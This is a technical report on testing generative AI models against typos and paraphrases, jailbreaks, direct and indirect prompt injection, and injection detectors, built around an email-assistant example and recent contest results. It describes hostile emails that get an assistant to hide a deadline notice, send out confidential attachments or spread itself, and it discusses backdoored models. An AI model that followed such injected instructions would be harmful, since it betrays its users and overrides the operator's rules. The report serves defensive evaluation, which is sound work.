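# Evaluating the robustness of generative AI models: input-variation tests, security tests and prompt-injection detection

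## What robustness means for a generative model, and why it takes three tests

A generative AI model produces text, code or images in response to an input, usually a request in ordinary language. Buyers and developers mostly compare these models by how well they do on tasks such as exam questions, programming problems and translations. Robustness evaluation measures how well a model still behaves when the input differs from what the developer had in mind. The request may be full of typing errors, the user may ask for something the developer has forbidden, or a document the model reads may contain instructions from a stranger. Evaluators use a different test for each case, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

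### Three questions about an email assistant

Suppose a company, the operator, has built an assistant on a large language model to read and answer email. The company has given it standing instructions, such as never to forward attachments outside the company. An employee, the user, types requests. The model can search the mailbox, mark messages as read and send replies. A filter checks each incoming message before the model reads it and holds back any that look hostile.

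An employee who asks the assistant "has anybdy moved thursdays budget meeting" wants the same answer as a colleague who types the question without errors. A perturbation is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same, such as a typo, odd spacing or a paraphrase. A robustness test, in the narrow sense of the term, checks whether a model's performance holds under perturbations made without malicious intent.

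A security test checks whether an adversary can make the system break a rule or act against its user. The adversary may be the user. If the employee tries to obtain output that the model's developer has forbidden, that is a jailbreak. If the employee types text meant to override the operator's instructions, such as the rule about attachments, that is a direct prompt injection. The adversary may also be a third party who never uses the assistant but places instructions in content the model reads, such as an email. This is an indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar scenario. A user asks for any urgent emails, and a fake marketing message in the mailbox is written to make the assistant mark a deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary-looking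 summary and misses the deadline.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in that scenario, so a security result means little without a threat model, which states who attacks, what they can change, what they know and what counts as success. The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Evaluators also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, with or without an attack present, because an assistant could resist every hostile email by refusing to open any email.

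A prompt-injection detector is a classifier that labels an input as an injection or as harmless, usually before the main model reads it. Testing it shows whether it flags hostile emails and passes harmless ones. Many detectors give each input a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. The employee in the IT department is likely to notice false positives before missed attacks, because their mailbox is full of harmless messages about phishing and passwords.

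### One word for several properties

Researchers use "robustness" both for the first of these properties alone and for all of them together. In *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat*, Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) distinguish tests of spelling and paraphrase from tests of resistance to injected instructions, and call the second kind "instruction-level robustness". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) group typo datasets and jailbreaks under adversarial robustness. Both usages are acceptable, so a buyer can't tell from a vendor's claim that a model is robust whether anyone has tested it against attacks.

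The EU AI Act treats errors and deliberate attacks separately. Its rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An office email assistant may well fall outside that class, but the distinction is still useful. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise within it or in its environment, in particular through its interaction with people or other systems. Typos fit this description. A hostile email falls under paragraph 5, which treats attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities as a matter of cybersecurity. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake.

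The employee who attempts a jailbreak fits neither paragraph well. A person with a valid login is not obviously an unauthorised third party, and a deliberate attack is hardly an error or a fault. One can argue that nobody authorised the employee to alter the system's outputs, but the text does not settle the point. The article also gives little detail on measurement. Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. No paragraph sets a numerical level for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.

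The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines robustness more broadly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, describes a robust system as one that keeps performing equally well "under a variety of circumstances", a definition taken from an international technical specification. The chapter places robustness next to accuracy under the heading "Valid and Reliable", and covers security and resilience together under a separate heading. It defines resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes. Security includes resilience, along with ways to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks.

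So far this resembles the European division, but NIST also writes that resilience "relates to robustness" and covers adversarial use of a model. The phrase "a variety of circumstances", taken literally, could include being under attack. Someone who calls a jailbreak test a robustness test can therefore cite the framework with some justification. The framework treats the two error rates by which evaluators judge a filter separately, as measures of accuracy. NIST is revising the framework, so these classifications may change. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks, already lists attacks on generative AI separately from those on predictive AI.

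### How the tests differ from a capability benchmark

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is an average. If the email assistant handles 90 of 100 well-typed requests correctly, it scores 90%.

A robustness test also uses that number, as a baseline. The evaluator adds typos to the same 100 requests, runs them again and takes the difference. If the assistant now gets 81 right, it has lost nine points. Without the baseline, the 81 is just a capability score on slightly harder questions. A second assistant that drops from 70 to 69 is more robust, but most companies would still be better off with the first.

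A security test has no such fixed set of questions, because the result depends on how hard somebody tries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran in spring 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents (models that act through tools) to violate their rules. The organisers then selected strong attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one query per forbidden behaviour, the attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, though the models themselves had not changed. These attacks had already worked on some model, so an attacker starting from scratch would need more attempts.

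Whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario matters just as much. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyse, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. However, participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew the exact action they had to provoke. Few real senders of hostile email have that advantage, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn.

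People in such a contest are adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the defence and its outputs. Rerunning old attacks on a new model is a much weaker test. It uses a static attack set, a fixed list that people wrote before they knew the model or defence under test, so a low ASR may only show that the list is out of date.

A detector test measures how many attacks the filter catches and how many harmless emails it flags. Lowering the threshold increases both. The usual way to combine them into one figure is F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks), but a high F1 can hide frequent false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) report a detector with an F1 above 0.98 that still blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They also object to judging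 a filter by the ASR of the whole system, because when an attack fails, that figure doesn't show whether the filter stopped it or the model ignored it.

A program that cannot tell safe from unsafe inputs can still get a better F1 score than one that can. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an agent's activity and labels each one safe or unsafe. In the version it uses, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision is the share of unsafe records, 0.527. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The model o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was only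 0.012 higher than the constant answer's. An email filter that blocks every message would also get a high F1 if the test set contained enough attacks.

### Whether security scores follow capability

Greater capability could make a model either harder or easier to attack, so a buyer can't rely on a capability score in place of a security test. A more capable model may be better at recognizing that a sentence in an email is part of the email's content and carries no authority. But it is also better at following instructions and carrying them out, including hostile ones.

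Scoring rules also affect the results. AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful multi-step tasks, measures how much of each task the agent completes. Wang and colleagues point out that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models they could compare across benchmarks, 0.89 out of 1. It also recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the worst result of the 18. Its AgentHarm score could reflect refusals or failed attempts, because the benchmark's scoring doesn't distinguish between them.

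The same model shows the problem on InjecAgent, a test of indirect prompt injection against agents with tools. It gave a valid output on only 116 of 300 items, and among those it resisted 32% of the attacks. The figure drops to 12% if the evaluator counts every invalid output as a successful attack, and rises to 74% if invalid outputs count as safe. Readers of a leaderboard would not normally think to ask which rule was used. The rule affects weak models' scores far more than strong models', because abler models tended to produce more valid outputs (a correlation of +0.55).

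In 2024, Ren and colleagues made the first broad attempt to measure how safety benchmark results relate to capability. They took 26 chat models of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral generation and combined each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks into one score. The score is the model's position along the first principal component, the single direction in which the benchmark results vary most, and it captured about 71% of the variance. They computed the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark across the models, after orienting every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of +100% would mean that the two ranked the models identically. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, and Ren and colleagues warned that developers could present a merely bigger model as a safer one, a practice they called safetywashing.

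The tests relevant here correlated with capability in opposite directions. AdvGLUE, which applies typos, word swaps, paraphrases and other alterations to standard language tasks, had a correlation of +65.5%. ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to trip up the models of their day, reached +81.5%. Three jailbreak tests came out between −28% and −43%, meaning that the more capable models of 2024 yielded to jailbreaks somewhat more often. The unaltered language tasks behind AdvGLUE had a correlation of +61.7%, so adding the alterations barely changed what the scores measured. This is roughly what one should expect when evaluators report only accuracy on the altered questions, and it is a good reason to report the drop from the clean baseline instead.

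Later studies cover newer models and find a relation that is weak or hard to pin down. The organisers of the 2025 contest saw some tendency for more capable models to resist more attacks, but it was too inconsistent to rely on. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini are similar in capability but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. *PropensityBench* (2025) compares a model's propensity for unsafe actions with its standing on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and finds a correlation of about 0.10 between standing and safety. Dziemian and colleagues compared their ASR with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and obtained r = −0.31, meaning that attacks tended to succeed less often on more capable models. With 13 models and p = 0.3, the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative relation to a mild positive one.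 The relation was consistent within the Claude family, where the largest model was the hardest to attack, but not across families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%.

Wang and colleagues provide the most careful numbers, measuring capability as the average of GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on a set of retail customer-service tasks across 20 models, and at +0.08 with safety under jailbreaks across 21 models. The jailbreak correlation was +0.34 when they extended the comparison to 41 models, with an interval from +0.03 to +0.60, but the increase from +0.08 is small enough to be noise.

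The studies used different attacks, models and measures of capability, so the shift from negative correlations in 2024 to these mildly positive ones does not establish that developers of the strongest models have since trained them harder to refuse, though they may have. Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples, using their own results. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from those 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Much published comment on safety and capability rests on samples not much larger than seven models.

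A model's safety seems to depend more on its developer than on its capability score. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability differed widely in safety from one organisation to another, and Dziemian and colleagues likewise gave more weight to model family and training recipe than to raw capability. Neither finding establishes causation, but both are reasons against substituting a capability score for a security test.

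Results on one security test don't reliably predict results on another. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Llama models that had looked safe when testers asked directly for harmful content complied several times more often, and in some cases orders of magnitude more often, once the testers added jailbreaks, while the rates for Claude models sometimes fell. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated strongly with resistance to jailbreaks (+0.72 across 19 models), as expected, since both measure compliance with harmful requests. For InjecAgent, where the attack arrives in content from outside, the correlation was +0.21 and indistinguishable from zero. A company that has checked whether its email assistant refuses forbidden requests from employees has therefore learned rather little about how the assistant will respond to a hostile email.

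| Test | Object under test | Who changes the input | What counts as failure | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark (for contrast) | The model | Nobody | A wrong answer | Average success on a fixed set of tasks |
| Robustness test | The model, or the whole assistant | The evaluator, without altering the correct answer | Performance falls after a harmless change | Drop from the clean baseline |
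| Security test | The model, or the whole assistant | An attacker: the user, or a third party whose content the model reads | The attacker reaches the stated goal | ASR, with its unit and the number of attempts, alongside utility |
| Detector test | The filter alone | An attacker for the hostile inputs, nobody for the harmless ones | The filter misses an attack or flags a harmless input | Recall and FPR at a stated threshold |

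## Which attack families each test covers

A security test measures resistance to a particular attacker, so an evaluator should describe the attacker before choosing the test. Many companies will be tempted to install whichever test suite is easiest to run and find out later which attacker it was designed for.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model has to specify which channel the attacker controls, and NIST lists four capabilities that can give an attacker one. An attacker with query access can type requests into the model. One with resource control can change documents, web pages or other material that the model reads while it works. Training data control gives access to the examples the model learns from, and model control gives access to its parameters. Knowing who the attacker is isn't enough to identify the channel, because one person can have several capabilities. For example,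 an employee who uses an email assistant has query access to it, but also has resource control over a colleague's assistant because they can email the colleague.

Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access and can calculate which changes to the input push the model towards a given answer. Some services return output scores, the probabilities that the model assigned to its words, which an attacker can use to check whether a change helped even when the model still refuses. In other cases, the attacker sees only the output text. NIST regards attacks with little or no inside knowledge as the most practical, and white-box tests as a way to examine the worst case.

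An attack developed on a model with public weights may also work on a closed one, so the levels of access are not fully separate. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, therefore includes attacks prepared on a substitute model in its guidance, *AI security testing*. Testers keep searching for attacks until they have spent as much effort as the attacker in question plausibly would.

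The goal has to be something the evaluator can observe. OWASP recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check and, for systems that take actions, checking those actions instead of scanning the model's text.

Here are two threat models for the email assistant. The limits on attempts are illustrative.

| | Hostile sender | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An outsider without an account | A user with a valid login |
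| Channel | Subject, body and attachments of emails to one employee | Requests typed to the assistant |
| Knowledge | Usually no output at all, but can practise on a public model | Output text, no scores |
| Goal | The assistant sends a confidential attachment to an outside address | The same |
| Evidence of success | The log of outgoing mail | The same |
| Limit | Ten emails | Fifty requests |
| Defences switched on | The operator's instructions and the filter on incoming mail | The operator's instructions only |

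Both attackers aim for the same entry in the mail log, but their attacks require different tests. The filter scans incoming messages, not the employee's requests, so a good detector result doesn't measure protection against the employee's attack. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks. Under that assumption, the likelihood of an indirect injection depends on whether the attacker can get hostile text into the data unnoticed, which by email may require little more than knowing an address.

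The operator should also list the attackers that the threat model leaves out, such as someone with a stolen password or a supplier who has tampered with the language model.

### How NIST and OWASP classify attacks

NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, groups attacks on generative AI by where they enter. In supply-chain attacks, which come before deployment, the attacker plants examples in the training data (data poisoning) or offers a doctored model for others to build on (model poisoning). Direct prompting attacks come from the system's primary user and include jailbreaks, direct prompt injections and attempts to extract the operator's instructions, the training data or details of the model itself. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who can alter material the model reads. It is possible because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares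 this flaw with the one behind SQL injection, an attack on databases.

NIST also sorts attacks by goal. An availability attack stops other people from using the system. An integrity attack makes the system serve the attacker's ends, and a privacy attack obtains restricted information. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system may be used.

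A hostile email can serve several of these goals. It could make the assistant carry out a long, pointless task before answering (availability), falsify a summary (integrity) or forward messages to an outside inbox (privacy). NIST also describes an email that makes the assistant send similar emails to all the user's contacts, spreading like a worm. A test suite that checks only for leaked data would record the first of these attacks as failed even when it worked.

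Failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy, fall outside NIST's taxonomy, so an employee's accidental typing errors have no place in it.

OWASP organises its guidance by procedure. Conventional security testing examines the software around the model. Performance validation compares the model's outputs with known correct ones. AI security testing simulates attacks. For generative AI, the main ones are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive data and insecure output handling, where another program uses the model's output without checking it. For agents, OWASP adds threats such as hijacked goals, unauthorised use of tools and poisoned memory.

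The NIST and OWASP classifications are mostly compatible, but some differences affect which test a company would run. NIST leaves conventional attacks on the platform to other taxonomies, while OWASP wants testers to combine tests for these attacks with AI-specific tests. OWASP also leaves the detection of poisoning to performance validation, although NIST treats poisoning as an attack family like any other.

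Input-variation tests and security tests also treat small changes of wording differently. In an input-variation test, the evaluator might swap a word for its synonym in an employee's question about a meeting and check whether the answer is still right. This is a perturbation, but the same swap in a hostile email would be a disguise, and a security test would check whether the attack gets through. OWASP tells testers to vary their attacks with synonyms, encodings or new formatting, and describes this as essentially an evasion test of the detection mechanisms.

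### The coverage table

OWASP asks testers to report every threat category they did not test, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". The table below shows which attack families a typical test of each type covers and which it misses. Security testing is split by whether the attack comes from a hostile user or from hostile content, because the two need separate threat models. "Covered" means that the test normally includes the family, "partly" means that coverage depends on the evaluator's choices, and "not covered" means that the test would normally miss the weakness. These are judgements about typical tests, and a particular suite may cover more or less.

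| Attack family | Robustness test | Security test: hostile user | Security test: hostile content | Detector test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural noise (no attacker) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Partly |
| Adversarial rewording | Partly | Covered | Partly | Partly |
| Role-play and false context | Not covered | Covered | Partly | Partly |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Not covered | Covered | Partly | Partly |
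| Multi-turn escalation | Not covered | Partly | Not covered | Not covered |
| Instruction override | Not covered | Partly | Covered | Covered |
| System-prompt extraction | Not covered | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Injection through documents or tool results | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Partly |
| Injection through images or audio | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Not covered |
| Resource exhaustion | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Not covered |
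| Data poisoning | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model or training-data extraction | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The robustness column is nearly empty because a robustness test contains no rule for the model to break. Adversarial rewording is marked "partly" because suites such as AdvGLUE include wordings chosen because they cause errors. But the list is fixed, and the test doesn't search for wordings that defeat the model being tested. Security tests don't cover natural noise, because the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure whether the assistant misreads typos. A detector test can show whether untidy but harmless messages set off false alarms, if the evaluator has included some.

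Rewording, role-play and encoding are standard techniques in tests with a hostile user. NIST groups them by why they work. Role-play makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Encoding puts a request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover. These techniques also work inside a document, but a test with hostile content covers them only if the evaluator varies how the injected text is worded and where it is hidden.

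In multi-turn escalation, the attacker works toward the goal over several messages, the first of which look harmless. OWASP calls for separate tests of this attack because resistance to a single message does not predict resistance over a whole session. Many test suites send only one message, so they do not cover it. A detector that scores each message separately can also miss the pattern. A hostile sender usually cannot use this attack because they have no ongoing conversation with the model.

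Instruction override is marked only "partly" for hostile users because generic lists of forbidden requests contain nothing about this operator's rule on attachments. OWASP recommends tailoring the attacks to the system, and gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that should not quote prices. System-prompt extraction, in which the attacker tries to obtain the operator's hidden instructions, also needs its own success check, because the evaluator has to compare the output with those instructions and a suite that looks for harmful content won't do that.

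Coverage of images, audio and resource exhaustion depends heavily on the tool. In 2024 OWASP reviewed five open-source tools for attacking generative AI and listed all of them as supporting only text. It credited each tool with covering two of 15 threats. All five covered evasion, four also covered direct prompt injection, and the fifth, Promptfoo, covered indirect prompt injection. None covered denial of service. The tools may have changed in the two years since, and OWASP tells readers to check for updates. NIST's March 2025 list of public benchmarks includes six for jailbreaks but only one, AgentDojo, for injections that hijack agents.

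Half of the entries in the detector column are marked "partly", mainly because the result depends on what the evaluator counts as an attack. A filter built to find injected instructions may let through a role-played request for forbidden content, but this is arguably not a failure, because the filter wasn't designed to stop such requests. PIDS-Bench has six attack subtypes, and a single recall figure averages over all of them.

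### What needs other methods

A poisoned model can pass every test in the table. The attacker may have trained it to misbehave only when a particular word or phrase appears (a backdoor), and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and safety training. OWASP's performance validation should detect poisoning that lowers the model's overall performance, but it will probably miss a backdoor if testers don't know the trigger.

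The alternatives mostly concern the supply chain. A data provider can publish cryptographic hashes so developers can verify that nobody has replaced the files. Developers can also search the model's internal workings for signs of a backdoor, or filter the training data, though NIST warns that poisoned items in a large collection may be very hard to find. A company that buys its model can do little of this, but it can follow NIST's other suggestion to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its outputs can do.

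Poisoned documents in a collection that the assistant searches are easier to test for. NIST classifies them under indirect prompt injection. OWASP has testers add documents through the access an attacker would realistically have, such as a wiki edit or a shared drive, and check whether the system's answers change.

In model extraction, an attacker sends large numbers of queries to learn the model's structure or parameters. The attack can succeed without any single query breaking a rule, so an ordinary ASR doesn't measure it. NIST reports that researchers have used this method to recover the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models. Owners can limit queries and look for suspicious patterns, but NIST cautions that a well-resourced attacker can get around both defenses.

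To test for training-data extraction, the evaluator must know what the model was trained on, or they may mistake leaked text for something the model made up. One method is to plant canaries, artificial records that are easy to recognise, in the training data and check whether the model later repeats them. This requires access to the training process.

Some weaknesses are in the software around the model. If an assistant's search component retrieves a confidential document for an employee who isn't allowed to see it, OWASP counts that as a failure even if the model then declines to quote it. OWASP also holds that a control written only into the operator's instructions is not enforced against injection. It recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the software that grants or denies access. For the email assistant, the tester would send a forged request directly to the mail system, telling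 it to email an attachment to an outside address, and check whether the request is blocked. This may well be the most useful test against the hostile sender, and it is probably one of the easiest to run.

### Why the labels mislead

Buyers can't tell from a test's name which rows of the table it covers. OWASP's procedure for prompt injection starts with a collection of attacks that includes jailbreak attempts, and lists offensive output among the unwanted results. A vendor who follows it could truthfully report resistance to "prompt injection" based on what others would call a jailbreak test.

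NIST's usage is not entirely consistent. Its glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack, which only the primary user can make, yet its discussion of indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques a third party can use. The taxonomy's index uses "Prompt Injection" for the category that the main text calls direct prompting attacks. NIST announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on the page where this index begins, so the main text is the safer reference. When reading a result about prompt injection, it's best to check who supplied the hostile text and what counted as success.

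"Robustness" causes similar trouble in test suites. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, describe a platform that ran 46 tests on 121 models and sorted the tests into nine groups. Three of these groups appear under the heading "Security & Robustness":

- Adversarial robustness uses AdvGLUE and an extended version of it, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text.
- Jailbreak robustness uses harmful requests disguised through manipulative instructions, through encoding, or by a second model that rewrites them.
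- Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs unlike those the model was trained on. It uses texts with typos or odd spacing, and texts rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible.

In this report's terms, the out-of-distribution group is a robustness test and the jailbreak group is a security test. The adversarial group is closer to a robustness test, because the usual failure is a wrong answer to a harmless question. Deniz and colleagues list the AdvGLUE items as "jailbreak prompts", but a model that misjudges a text's sentiment has not broken a rule. They also write that the alterations change the text's "semantic intent". If that were true of many items, the correct answers might change too, and the test would no longer measure robustness.

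The scores support separating the jailbreak group from the other two. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and xAI's Grok 3 mini both scored 66.3 out of 100 for adversarial robustness, but they scored 91.9 and 47.4 respectively for jailbreak robustness. Grok 3 mini did better on typos and unusual styles, scoring 89.6 against 85.0 for gpt-oss-120b. Averaging all three groups would hide most of these differences. Across the models, adversarial and out-of-distribution scores had a correlation of 0.75, so rewording and typos seem to test related abilities.

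Even the jailbreak score combines very different results. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.9 against manipulative instructions and 96.2 against encoded requests, but only 20 against the simple adaptive attacker, a model that rewrites its attacks. The published score, 70.3, is the average of the three. Deniz and colleagues found an average gap of 47 points between a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test, compared with 13.6 points for the typo and style test. A high score against one family of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists another attack family.

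The leaderboard entries "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3" refer to GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, according to an appendix. None of these is its developer's largest model. The groups also change between versions of the platform. The first paper on it, *aiXamine* (2025), had eight groups, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

The most serious gap for the email assistant is that none of the 46 tests places hostile instructions in outside content. This is consistent with Deniz and colleagues' stated threat model, in which the attacker queries the model directly. But a company that read only the heading "Security & Robustness" could easily assume that the tests covered hostile email.

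## Testing robustness to harmless changes in the input

In a robustness test, the evaluator has to show that each change to the input was harmless and that the change, rather than chance, caused any loss of performance. If the evaluator neglects either point, the test can show a large drop in performance for a model that behaves sensibly. The test needs no threat model because there is no attacker.

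### The procedure

The evaluator starts with questions whose answers they know, because the same answer key has to apply to every version of a question. For a language model, they can use a public exam such as MMLU. For the email assistant, the company could fill a test mailbox with invented messages and write questions about them.

The evaluator then generates perturbed versions of the input. A short program can insert typos or spaces, and another language model can write paraphrases. The evaluator should record how much each version changes, since putting a typo in every second word is a much harsher test than replacing one word with a synonym. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) sets the number of words to alter, which makes typos and synonyms easier to compare.

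Then the evaluator checks that the correct answer has stayed the same. Suppose an employee asks, "Has anyone moved Thursday's budget meeting?" and a model rewrites this as "Is the budget meeting still on Thursday?" If the meeting has moved to Friday, the correct answer changes from yes to no, even though the two questions look interchangeable.

Some of this checking is automated. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) accepts a rewritten problem only if it keeps the original numbers and correct answer, and then has a language model judge whether the meaning is also unchanged. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one model as a judge and a second to test whether each version logically implies the other. People then compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that the two questions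 had the same meaning. That is a good result, but a few questions in every hundred may still have changed meaning, which matters because the performance drops that such studies report are often only a few points.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. One model rewrote 285 questions, and two models from other developers independently judged each rewrite. The study excluded any rewrite that either model rejected, without trying to repair it, and did not select rewrites based on the tested models' answers. Selecting them that way would make it easy for evaluators to get the result they wanted.

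The evaluator then runs the clean and perturbed versions on the same model with the same settings. Language models pick words partly at random, so one question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Repeated runs show how much of the variation is due to this randomness.

The last step is to compare the results question by question. The usual statistical test is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If, on a test of 100 questions, five correct answers become wrong after typos are added and no wrong answers become correct, the exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.06, so the five-point drop could still be due to chance.

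Finding no significant drop in performance does not show that a model is robust. That requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference in performance is within a margin too small to matter. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points on reasoning models answering law-school admission questions under different prompts.

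### What evaluators change

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts text perturbations into four groups. The examples below apply them to the question about the budget meeting.

| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level noise | Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces, missing small words such as "the" | "Has anyone mvoed Thurs day's budget meeting?" |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at the start and end | The same question between two rows of quotation marks |
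| Added context | A persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement | "I work in accounts and this is important to me. Has anyone moved Thursday's budget meeting?" |
| Paraphrase | Different words, different sentence structure, or both | "Did someone reschedule Thursday's budget meeting?" |

Employees often make typos but rarely type rows of quotation marks. Such padding is more likely to come from software that assembles the prompt, so operators who test for it learn more about their own code than about their users. Typos also vary in realism. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of perturbations with software to apply them, offers both rule-based and model-written typos because the two may affect a language model differently.

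Some studies include changes that are not perturbations in the narrow sense. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites instructions in five ways, one of which makes the request ambiguous by adding conditional clauses and hedges such as "roughly". A model may be right to respond differently to an ambiguous request.

In multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can also change the order of the options, moving the correct answer from A to B, C and D in turn and updating the key. If the model keeps choosing A whichever option is there, it has a bias towards the letter or the position. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, cites an earlier study in which reordering reduced GPT-4's accuracy by about 2–3%, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the figure is only of historical interest. Brittlebench's 15 perturbations do not include option order. Users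 seldom give an email assistant multiple-choice questions, so option order matters mainly to anyone who chooses the assistant's model by its exam scores.

The procedure is the same for models that take images or sound. The evaluator might blur, darken or compress a photograph, or add street noise to a recorded question. These changes must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If a receipt is so blurred that nobody can read the total, the correct answer is no longer the same, and a model should not lose points for responding that the total is unreadable.

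### Measuring the difference

Suppose the company asks its assistant four questions, each in five versions, and scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
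| Score | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% | |

The clean score is 75% and the four perturbed scores average 56.25%, so the mean drop is 18.75 percentage points. The worst-case drop, from typos, is 50 points. The range, the difference between the best and worst scores across all versions, is also 50 points. The range is larger than the worst-case drop only when some perturbation improves the score, as happened in Brittlebench. In that study, quotation marks around the prompt lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.87 points, while extra spaces raised it by 1.46, which gives a range of about 3.3.

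None of these figures shows whether the assistant fails the same questions each time, so evaluators also measure consistency. In the example, the assistant answers three of four questions correctly in at least one version (75%), but only question A in every version (25%). It answers the other two correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. Evaluators need to report the number of versions with these figures, because adding versions can only raise the first percentage and lower the second.

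A model's results can vary across paraphrases of the same question even when its average accuracy barely changes. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families of 2025, on factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing typically changed accuracy by no more than five points. But on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result over all versions, and up to 47% of the sets of question versions contained conflicting results. Average accuracy changed little because some answers went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right.

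In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and attributed 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the wording and the example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so an operator can't eliminate this variability by finding one good wording.

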